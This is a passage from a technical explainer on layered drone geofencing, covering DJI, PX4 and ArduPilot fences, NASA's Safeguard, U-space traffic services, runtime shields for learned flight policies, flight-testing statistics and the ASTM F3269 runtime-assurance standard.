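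The change to warnings cannot have caused the collision, because it reached the United States four days later. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed (Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025)). DJI said that even the older software would not stop a flight into a temporary zone unless the drone had first downloaded the updated list of restrictions (*The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty*).

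The fires broke out on 7 January, so a list downloaded earlier would not have included them. None of these accounts establishes whether the drone had a newer list, so the fence may have malfunctioned or may have lacked the data. A shield using a map from 6 January would not have included the fires either.

### Fences in PX4 and ArduPilot

In open autopilots, the operator draws or uploads the geofence boundaries. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the possible responses to a breach: do nothing, warn, hold position, return, land or terminate the flight. Termination can stop the motors or release a parachute. Because this is dangerous, PX4 disables it by default.

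The ordinary PX4 fence acts only after the drone has crossed it. A drone that crosses at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared would travel 22.5 metres past the fence before it stopped. If the operator had chosen "hold position", the drone would then hold at the point where it crossed. An older page, PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, lists an experimental setting that used the drone's predicted motion to trigger the fence early. The current page does not list this setting.

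PX4's developers have since added a "contingency geofence", a second boundary at a fixed horizontal distance inside the first. A drone that reaches the inner boundary can hold, return or land, and the operator can reserve termination for the outer one. The feature is off until the operator sets a margin. The term comes from SORA, the risk assessment method that many countries use to approve complex operations. The feature is in PX4's development version but not in version 1.18, which PX4 lists as the current stable release.

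For a multirotor, PX4 recommends a margin of at least v²/(2a) at the drone's maximum speed, plus extra for tailwind, position error and delay. This is essentially the earlier margin formula with the speed fixed at its maximum. A drone with a 36-metre margin has to stop 36 metres from the fence even if it is moving at only 1 metre per second. With the position error, delay and braking assumed earlier, a shield could let it come within about 3.4 metres. PX4 doesn't check whether the margins overlap in a narrow corridor, which would put the drone in breach everywhere. The margin doesn't apply to the altitude limit, which still triggers only after a breach.

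PX4 checks some flights in advance. With a contingency fence, it rejects a mission if any leg comes too close to the boundary. For a single "go to" command, it checks only the target, not the path, so the drone could cross a no-fly zone on the way. A policy that streams velocities has no mission or target to check, so the fence can only respond to the drone's position.

A pilot can override the contingency fence by switching to another flight mode, and the fence then does nothing until the next breach. The operator should prevent the program running the policy from making the same switch. Otherwise, the policy could resume flying towards the boundary as soon as PX4 stopped it.

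According to ArduPilot, a multirotor in Loiter mode will normally stop short of a fence if the operator has set up object avoidance. In Loiter, a pilot steers the drone, and it holds its position when the pilot lets go of the sticks. An engineer who sends a policy's commands through a different mode would have to test whether the drone still stops. ArduPilot's *Fences* describes a margin setting for how far the drone should stay from a horizontal boundary, and an optional warning to the ground station when the drone comes closer than that.

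Fixed-wing aircraft do not get this protection, so ArduPilot advises operators to draw fences that allow for the aircraft's path after a breach. ArduPilot's *GeoFencing* lists four breach responses for these aircraft: report the breach, return to the launch point, fly to a set return point, or fly there while the pilot controls the throttle. By default, the pilot can't change the flight mode until the aircraft is back inside the fence. For competitions and other flights that need a stricter response, ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a system that irreversibly terminates the flight as soon as the aircraft breaches the fence.

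ArduPilot's guides for multirotors are inconsistent about overrides. One says pilots cannot change modes during a breach, while another explains how to override the fence and says a backup fence then applies 20 metres further out. Either way, the operator can set up a radio controller switch that disables every fence.

ArduPilot measures its altitude limit from the take-off point by default, which causes the problem described earlier when the ground falls away. The operator can choose height above terrain instead. The drone then refuses to arm without terrain data, and treats the limit as breached if it can't determine its height above the ground in flight. A shield designer could copy this rule so that the shield doesn't assume an unknown altitude is safe.

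### Safeguard's separate hardware

An autopilot fence shares its computer and sensors with the autopilot, so one fault can disable both. Safeguard, the NASA box that can signal a drone to cut its motors, avoids this by having its own processor, satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. Its designers added a second positioning system that uses ground transmitters for places where buildings block satellite signals.

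Safeguard can cut the motors at the terminate boundary, which lies a distance ε from the limit, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel without power. A warning boundary lies farther from the limit, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by a factor ρ, which the operator sets above 1. Young, Dill and colleagues explain in *SAFEGUARD* that the two boundaries control separate output lines. The warning line usually goes to the autopilot, which can try to turn the drone away. The terminate line goes to an independent mechanism, such as a parachute or a power switch, because the autopilot may have failed.

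Safeguard's warning and cutoff distances can be larger than a shield's margin. Without wind or air resistance, a drone 60 metres up takes about 3.5 seconds to fall. At 10 metres per second, it would travel 35 metres in that time, and with ρ at 1.5, the warning would come at about 52 metres. The shield margin calculated earlier for this speed was 18.5 metres, so Safeguard would cut the motors before the shield started to brake.

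The designer therefore has to include the terminate boundary in the shield's rule. At a height of 60 metres, the drone has to keep its speed towards the limit below its distance from the limit divided by 3.5 seconds, so it can still get close to the limit, but only slowly. This condition has the same form as the barrier condition v ≤ α(x_max − x), with α about 0.29 per second.

Dill and colleagues base their case for Safeguard on the "simplex" idea, in which a small, simple system that engineers can afford to certify constrains a complex one that would cost too much to certify. The argument for adding a shield to a learned policy is much the same. The NASA team wrote Safeguard's software to the agency's standard for mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft, and used a proof assistant to verify many of the functions that check whether a point lies inside a polygon.

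Those proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the code rounds numbers. To check the effect of rounding, the team compared the code with its formal specification at 200 points for each of 500 polygons, and checked that every point where the two disagreed lay very close to an edge. The proofs cover the geometry, but the distance a drone travels as it falls depends on vehicle data that the operator loads before the flight.

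The team also flew Safeguard on several multirotors, sometimes close to buildings to degrade the satellite signal. In many of these tests, the terminate signal made the drone land instead of cutting its power, to avoid wrecking it. The flights are therefore better evidence that the terminate signal works than that a falling drone would come down inside the limit.

Safeguard and a shield protect against different failures. A shield needs an autopilot that carries out its commands, whereas Safeguard can still act if the policy, the shield and the autopilot have all stopped working.

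### Traffic management before and during a flight

Traffic management adds information that a single drone does not have, such as where other drones plan to fly. Before a flight, the operator submits a route as a series of volumes with start and end times. The service compares these volumes with airspace restrictions and other operators' plans. If two planned routes use the same volume between 14:00 and 14:05, one drone has to take another route or wait. Resolving such conflicts before takeoff is called strategic deconfliction. During the flight, conformance monitoring compares the drone's reported position with the approved volumes.

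The European Union's U-space regulation, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, requires operators in U-space airspace to use four services. Network identification shares the drone's identity and position, and traffic information reports nearby aircraft. Geo-awareness supplies current zones and temporary restrictions. Flight authorisation approves the planned airspace volumes, normally in the order requests arrive, although emergency and other special flights have priority. The provider must keep checking approved flights against new restrictions and can change or withdraw an approval. Member states can also require conformance monitoring.

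In Europe, "geo-awareness" also refers to a function that EU product rules require in many drones sold for the open category. It stores zone data and warns the pilot of a possible breach. A manufacturer may add a function that blocks the drone from entering a zone, but the rules don't require one. DJI's current warnings fit this approach.

In the United States, the proposed Part 146 would regulate companies that provide similar services as "automated data service providers". Each would need FAA certification and a separate authorisation for every service, including strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025). An operator flying under Part 108 could hire a provider or become one. According to Commercial UAV News, the provider would be responsible for trustworthy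 data, and the operator would have to show that the drone's automation uses it safely.

When a drone leaves its approved volume, conformance monitoring raises an alarm but does not steer the drone. Under the U-space regulation, the provider must alert the operator, other operators nearby, other service providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic control units. The operator then has to bring the drone back or end the flight, while the others keep their aircraft clear.

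These alerts come too late to replace a shield. Suppose the position report takes one second to arrive, the alert takes another second and the operator needs five seconds to respond. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 105 metres in those seven seconds. The alerts are still valuable because, unlike a shield, they can warn people outside the operator's company, such as a helicopter crew, that a drone is out of control.

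### The layers side by side

| Layer | What triggers it | Does it plan ahead? | Who can override it | Source of its map | What it assures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI's old geofence | A position in or near a zone | No, beyond stopping at the edge | The user or DJI, by unlocking | DJI | No published guarantee |
| DJI's current warnings | A position in or near a zone | No | The pilot, by flying on | Official data in the US | A warning, if the data are current |
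| PX4's ordinary fence | A breach | Only for missions and "go to" targets | The pilot, by changing mode | The operator | A response after the breach |
| PX4's contingency fence | A fixed distance from the fence | As above, plus room to stop | The pilot, by changing mode | The operator | No breach, if the margin is large enough |
| ArduPilot's fence | A breach, or an approach in some modes | In some modes | The pilot, with a switch | The operator | Depends on vehicle, mode and settings |
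| Safeguard | The distance the drone could travel without power | Yes, for a loss of power | Not the autopilot | The operator, before take-off | Termination inside the limit, if the vehicle data are right |
| Flight authorisation | A request or a new restriction | Yes, by route and time | The provider, by changing the approval | Authorities and other operators | No known conflict between approved plans |
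| Conformance monitoring | A position outside the approved volume | No | The operator can ignore an alert | The approved plan | Alerts to people who may be affected |
| Shield | An action that could make a breach unavoidable | Yes, for every modelled outcome | Whoever the designer allows | The operator, ideally from official data | No breach, if the model and data are right |

The shield is the only layer in the table that checks each of the policy's actions before the drone carries it out. It can also enforce rules that depend on the drone's history. But the older layers are available now. An operator can switch on a PX4 fence in a few minutes, whereas a shield needs a model of the drone and a computation that may take hours or longer.

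### A delivery flight that meets a new restriction

Suppose a drone is carrying a package at 15 metres per second when a fire breaks out near its route, and the authorities close the airspace around the fire. The edge of the closed zone is 900 metres ahead, so the drone would reach it in one minute. The operator has set the autopilot's contingency margin to 36 metres, enough for the earlier example of a drone at this speed with a tailwind. The layers could then act in this order:

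| Distance from the zone | Layer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | Traffic service and route planner | Replace the route |
| About 72 m | Shield | Brake or turn away |
| 36 m | PX4's contingency fence | Hold position |
| 0 m | PX4's outer fence | Land or terminate |

The traffic service acts first, because it receives the restriction and can check the whole route. It withdraws or changes the approval and sends the new zone to the operator's planner. If this takes 20 seconds, the drone still has 600 metres left, plenty of room for a smooth detour. The planner should keep the new route well over 72 metres from the zone so the shield doesn't have to intervene.

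If the planner fails or the policy keeps following the old route, the shield acts next. The closure message has to reach the shield as well as the planner, so that the automaton can mark the zone as active. The shield should also keep the drone out of the autopilot's margin, because otherwise the autopilot would take control even when the shield was working correctly. At this speed, the shield needs about 36 metres to stop the drone, so it begins to brake 72 metres from the zone.

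The autopilot's fence takes over if the shield's computer crashes or the shield makes a mistake. With the contingency fence, the drone stops just outside the zone. PX4's stable version has only the ordinary fence, so the same drone would travel almost 33 metres into the zone before it stopped. The operator could draw that fence 36 metres outside the zone instead, but then no second fence would land the drone if it kept going.

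This backup works only if the autopilot has the new zone, and PX4 rejects any fence uploaded in flight that the drone would immediately breach. If the zone appears around the drone, the old fence stays in place, and the grace-period rule in the shield's automaton has to bring the drone out. If the drone is outside the zone but less than 36 metres away, PX4 accepts the upload and immediately makes the drone hold position, so the operator should wait until the drone is further away before sending the new fence.

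Safeguard would not help here, because the operator loads its limits before take-off. If the autopilot failed completely, Safeguard could keep the drone inside the area approved for the flight but not out of a new zone within that area. The remaining protections would be an independent way for the operator to end the flight and alerts from conformance monitoring that give firefighting crews a chance to move away.

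All the layers that protect the new zone depend on receiving the message about it. If the drone loses its data link before the closure, the planner, shield and autopilot will keep using the old map, even if all three work correctly. The automaton can limit this risk by treating old data like an expired approval. For example, after 30 seconds without an update, the shield could allow only actions that take the drone towards a permitted landing site. The drone would cover 450 metres in that time, so it would start diverting before it reached the zone. The landing site and the route to it would still have to lie outside the closure, which the drone could not check without the link.

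## Testing the shielded drone and finding what the guarantee omits

A shield's guarantee holds only if its rules, its model of the drone and its data are correct. Engineers can start testing these at a desk and finish with flights near a virtual fence, so that early mistakes do little damage.

### Checking the automaton with short histories

An engineer can test the automaton without a drone by feeding it short histories and comparing its outputs with the judgments of someone who knows the rule but did not write the formula. Suppose the rule is that a drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps. The drone is either inside or outside at each step, so there are 16 possible four-step histories. The automaton should reject the three that contain at least three consecutive steps inside and accept the other 13. Longer histories can reveal loopholes, such as the one described earlier, in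 which the drone repeatedly leaves the zone for a single step.

The engineer should also feed in raw coordinates and times, such as points a metre on either side of each wall and moments just before and after an approval expires. These tests can reveal swapped coordinates, mixed units or a clock in the wrong time zone.

### Comparing logged flights with the model

The next test checks the abstract model against real flights, which a pilot or the ordinary autopilot can fly in open space. At each step the drone logs its state, the command and the next state. A program checks that the model includes every transition in the log. Suppose the model assumes that a drone under full braking loses at least 2.5 metres per second in each half-second step. If the log shows a drop from 14.6 to only 12.9, the real drone braked at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of at least 5. The designer then has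 to correct the model and recompute the shield.

The flights must include the manoeuvres that the shield relies on, such as hard braking with the heaviest package and a low battery. An hour of gentle cruising yields 7,200 half-second transitions but almost no information about braking.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, found a mismatch of this kind on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their continuous safety filter works much like the earlier one for racing drones. They tried to keep the load factor (the g-force on the pilot) between 0.2 and 4 g by limiting the commanded value to that range. This would have been enough if the aircraft had responded as their simple model predicted, but the real response was more complicated, and the measured load factor overshot the limits by fractions of a g. They suggest adding a margin or modelling the response in more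 detail.

A single transition outside the model disproves it. Since the model could still be wrong however many transitions fit it, the check is worth running on every later flight too.

### Simulating bad policies and strong gusts

A shield should work with any policy. A well-trained policy is a poor test because it may rarely approach a boundary, so in simulation the engineer can replace it with random and deliberately bad policies.

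A random policy needs to start near the fence, because a drone that moves 7.5 metres in a random direction every half second typically takes about six minutes to get 200 metres from where it started. A deliberately bad policy can fly at the nearest wall at full speed, aim for the corner between two zones, or enter a restricted area just before its approval expires. It can also pick whichever allowed action leaves the drone closest to danger, which tests the guarantee that every allowed action is safe.

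The simulated gusts should also push the drone towards the boundary at the worst moment. If a breach occurs while the gusts are within the disturbance bound, the code, the table or the model is wrong. When gusts exceed the bound, the engineer should expect breaches and measure their size.

The ceiling shield for rising air assumes that the air lifts the drone by at most 2 metres per step, and such a test can show what happens when the lift is greater. If the air lifts the drone by 3 metres per step, a drone that starts a permitted full-speed climb at 108 metres reaches 115 metres, one metre above the highest safe height at that speed. The shield's table contains no allowed action for this state. A carelessly written program might pass on the policy's command, and the drone would keep climbing. If the designer has instead programmed it to brake and then descend as hard as possible, the drone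 peaks at 124 metres and returns to 120 four seconds later.

### Flying against a virtual fence

For the first flights with the shield, the virtual fence should lie far enough inside the real one that a complete failure of the shield does no harm. For a drone flying at 15 metres per second, an engineer might allow 3 metres for position error, 30 metres for a safety pilot who takes two seconds to react, and 28 metres for braking at 4 metres per second squared. The virtual fence would then be at least 61 metres inside the real one. The drone can start slowly under a conventional controller, then fly with a deliberately bad policy, and finally with the learned one.

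In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues followed this approach with an F-16, running 14 test scenarios in five flights. They set a virtual geofence, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, far above the ground. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and at one point spent about 25 seconds trying to roll the jet towards the fence. The jet never crossed the fence or the altitude limits, but it bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the filter began to act relatively far from the floor. The filter's model does not include wind, so these results provide little evidence about how well the filter would work on a small drone in gusts.

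Shield AI, a defence technology company, used simulated terrain in the same way. Logan (2025) reports in *Resilient Shield* that in August 2025 the company's autonomy software steered a small remote-controlled aircraft towards a simulated hazard, and a separate monitor intervened in time. Logan doesn't give the number of attempts, so the account is evidence that such a test is practical but doesn't establish how reliable the monitor is.

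### Measures that have to go together

Five measures cover most of what an operator needs to know, but each can mislead if taken alone:

| Measure | How to record it | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Boundary crossings per flight, from an independent position source | Flights that never approached a boundary |
| Smallest distance to the boundary | The minimum for each flight, with the speed towards the boundary | An average that hides the worst flight |
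| Intervention rate | Share of steps at which the shield changed or forbade the policy's choice | A missing zone, which lowers the rate |
| Mission completion | Share of flights that finished the task | Flights that pass because the drone stayed on the ground |
| Decision time | Longest time from sensor reading to command | An average that hides rare delays |

A low intervention rate may mean that the policy has learned to keep its distance, that the day was calm, or that the shield's map lacked a zone the drone flew through.

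A high override rate doesn't prove that a shield is useful either. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones per run on crossing and merging routes. A learned policy adjusted each drone's speed to keep the drones at least 100 metres apart, while satellite positioning errors made other drones seem further away than they were. A filter replaced any speed command that failed a safety condition, calculated for the worst positions consistent with an assumed error. With the largest assumed error, the filter overrode nearly every decision when the actual errors were small. With smaller assumed errors, it overrode relatively few. The number of near misses didn't fall noticeably in either case.

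Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter's condition, which covered only the next second, while the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. A shield computed backwards from the error states covers a longer period, so it may not have this problem. Repeating the same simulated flights and gusts with the shield on and off, and comparing the breaches, would test this.

Some trials may not test the geofence. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), language models controlled simulated drones through a server with its own geofence. No drone left the permitted zone in 110 trials that called for a geofence violation, but in 48 of them the language model declined to send the command, so only 62 tested the geofence. The study also scores mission completion separately, because a model that scored 40 out of 40 on the main tasks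 earned 10 of those points in trials where the correct result was not to fly.

### The breach rate that 300 clean flights allow

If each flight has an independent probability p of a breach, the probability of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 flights,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A drone that breached its fence on 1% of flights would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 flights without a breach. After a run of clean flights, the upper limit on the breach rate is roughly three divided by the number of flights, so an operator needs about 3,000 clean flights to support a limit of 0.1%. A single breach in 300 flights would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. By the same one-in-twenty standard, the 62 trials of the simulated geofence are consistent with a failure rate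 of up to 4.7%, and the 14 F-16 scenarios with one of up to 19%.

These figures are valid only if the flights are independent and resemble the flights the operator plans to make. Three hundred flights along one route on one calm afternoon share the same wind, map and satellite conditions, so they are closer to one test repeated many times. An engineer can run hundreds of thousands of simulated flights, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulator. If the engineer changes the shield or retrains the policy, the flight count starts again from zero.

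### Failures that a correct shield does not prevent

Even a correct shield can fail if it gets bad data, if its commands arrive late or if the drone can't carry them out. Each problem leaves different evidence in the logs:

| Failure | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Wrong satellite position | Jumps that the motion sensors don't confirm, or disagreement with an independent tracker |
| Lost satellite position | Missing position fixes and growing uncertainty |
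| Mixed height references | A steady gap between two heights, or a ratio of 3.28 if one is in feet |
| Outdated zone map | A map older than the latest official notice |
| Late commands | More than one time step between a sensor reading and the resulting command |
| Motor failure | Motors at their limit while the drone accelerates less than commanded |
| Conflicting rules | A step with no allowed action |

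The drone's own log can't reliably reveal a breach caused by a position error, because it records where the drone estimated itself to be. Test flights therefore need a second source, such as a tracker on the ground. Zongo and Wei note that reflections from buildings can cause errors of tens of metres. Raising the allowance for position error from 3 metres to 42, one of the values they tested, would increase the earlier margin from 18.5 metres to 57.5 for a drone flying at 10 metres per second in calm air. Margins that wide on both sides of a corridor would overlap if the corridor were narrower than 115 metres.

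Zongo and Wei also tried giving the policy pessimistic positions instead of overriding its commands. Near misses fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated run, averaged over all levels of satellite error, but rose from 0.02 to 0.08 with perfect satellite data. The method provides no guarantee, so a designer could use it alongside the shield.

**Height and maps.** An engineer can catch many height errors before take-off by comparing every height reading with the surveyed height of the launch point. A steady gap may mean that one height is measured from the ellipsoid and the other from sea level. To find map errors, the operator can check each flight log against the official restrictions in force at the time. The intervention count won't reveal map errors, because a shield doesn't intervene at a zone missing from its map.

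The safety proof for *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework that switches a drone between an untrusted controller and a safe one, assumes that the switching program runs at least once every Δ seconds. The program hands control to the safe controller if anything the untrusted one might do could make the drone unsafe within 2Δ. This leaves up to Δ until the next check and another Δ for the safe controller to start. In 104 hours of simulated flight, safe controllers took over 109 times and the drone crashed 34 times, each time because the safe controller had not run in time. The software used ordinary operating-system timers, which don't guarantee that a program runs on schedule.

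A quadrotor that loses a motor can no longer brake as the model assumes, so the actions in the shield's table may not be safe. Checking logged transitions during flight can detect this, but the shield then has to hand over to a system that needs less control of the aircraft, such as a parachute or NASA's Safeguard.

**Conflicting rules.** A single shield computed for all the rules always leaves the drone an allowed action, as long as the shield's assumptions hold. Rules can still conflict when a zone appears without enough notice or when separate systems enforce separate rules. In November 2025, Shield AI tested a case in which an aircraft was caught between terrain and traffic on its right, and it escaped by turning left and climbing. A harder test would add an altitude ceiling above the aircraft and a no-fly zone to its left. The designer has to decide before the flight which rule the drone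 should break if it can't follow them all, and the log should record which one it broke.

### Verified enforcers and the default action

De Niz, Andersson and Moreno, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, address late commands in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They describe two small programs called enforcers. A logical enforcer works like a post-posed shield, and its "enforceable states" are the same thing as a winning region. A temporal enforcer sends a default command, such as hovering, if no checked command has arrived shortly before the deadline.

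They tested both on a Parrot minidrone in a laboratory, with a person at a game controller in place of an unpredictable policy. Cameras tracked the drone, and a general-purpose logic solver checked each command. The researchers could not guarantee how long the solver would take, but when it took too long, the temporal enforcer took over and kept the drone inside the virtual fence. A precomputed table would be much faster, but the system would still need the temporal enforcer because the policy itself might be late.

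An enforcer also needs protection from the rest of the software, because an operating system crash can stop the enforcer too. De Niz, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems*, protect the enforcers' code with a small verified hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system. The drone must receive exactly one command per period, from an enforcer. A command from the logical enforcer must also be based on sensor data from the same period, so the system can't send an old command late. In one test, the team deliberately crashed the operating system and the trusted programs kept running. A video on SEI's project page shows a drone still hovering after such a crash.

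The default command must be safe in every enforceable state, because the temporal enforcer sends it without checking the drone's current state. In the ceiling example, "level off" is safe in calm air. It isn't safe in rising air, because a drone in level flight at 120 metres has to descend to stay below the ceiling. "Descend" would be safe there, but not just above the ground. The designer could give the temporal enforcer its own height reading and two default commands, but there would be more code to verify.

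### ASTM F3269 and runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is the aviation industry's name for the "simplex" approach behind Safeguard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes a general architecture for it. ASTM is an international standards organisation. Its components correspond closely to the parts of a shielded drone:

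| Component in F3269 | Its job | Equivalent in a shielded drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task without full assurance | Learned policy |
| Input manager | Validates data and checks its consistency | Code that checks position, map and time |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who controls the output | Lookup in the shield's table |
| Switch | Passes on one output | Code that forwards or replaces the action |
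| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Fallback action |

Every component except the complex function, here the learned policy, needs evidence that engineers developed it with enough rigour. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard's 2021 edition, explain that these components need the same assurance level as the job they protect. If the policy's job is safety-critical, the shield, the fallback and the code that checks the map must all meet the highest level.

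The monitor and the recovery function must also cover every condition in which the policy operates. If either is missing in some condition, the designer has to add it or forbid flight there. Within its model, a winning region meets this requirement for the airspace rules, since every state has a check and at least one allowed action. But a fallback can obey the airspace rules and still be a bad choice. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* reports that in July 2023, as many as 440 of the 500 drones in a Melbourne light show tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and almost 350 were lost in the water. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, blames an unspecified technical glitch.

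ASTM distinguishes the bound the aircraft must not cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, so an operator can't blame a breach on the policy alone. The 2017 edition breaks down the time the threshold must allow for. If the sensors take 0.1 seconds, the shield 0.05 and the autopilot 0.15 to begin the manoeuvre, the total is the 0.3-second delay in the earlier margin formula. The threshold must also leave time for the manoeuvre itself.

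When several monitors disagree, the safety monitor must still make one unambiguous choice. F3269 lets the designer set the order of priority. It also permits several recovery functions, including a human pilot, whereas the temporal enforcer depends on one default command that is always safe. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a German Aerospace Center cargo aircraft that ends its flight if it violates its geofence, to keep it from flying over populated areas.

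F3269 is a framework with no fixed pass mark, so the designer derives specific requirements from it, such as a maximum decision time, and then has to verify them. One of its aims is to let a developer update the complex function after certification with few changes to the rest of the system. This suits a learned policy, because the shield's proof doesn't depend on how the policy works. But a heavier battery changes how the drone brakes, so the engineer would have to repeat the logged flights and perhaps recompute the shield.
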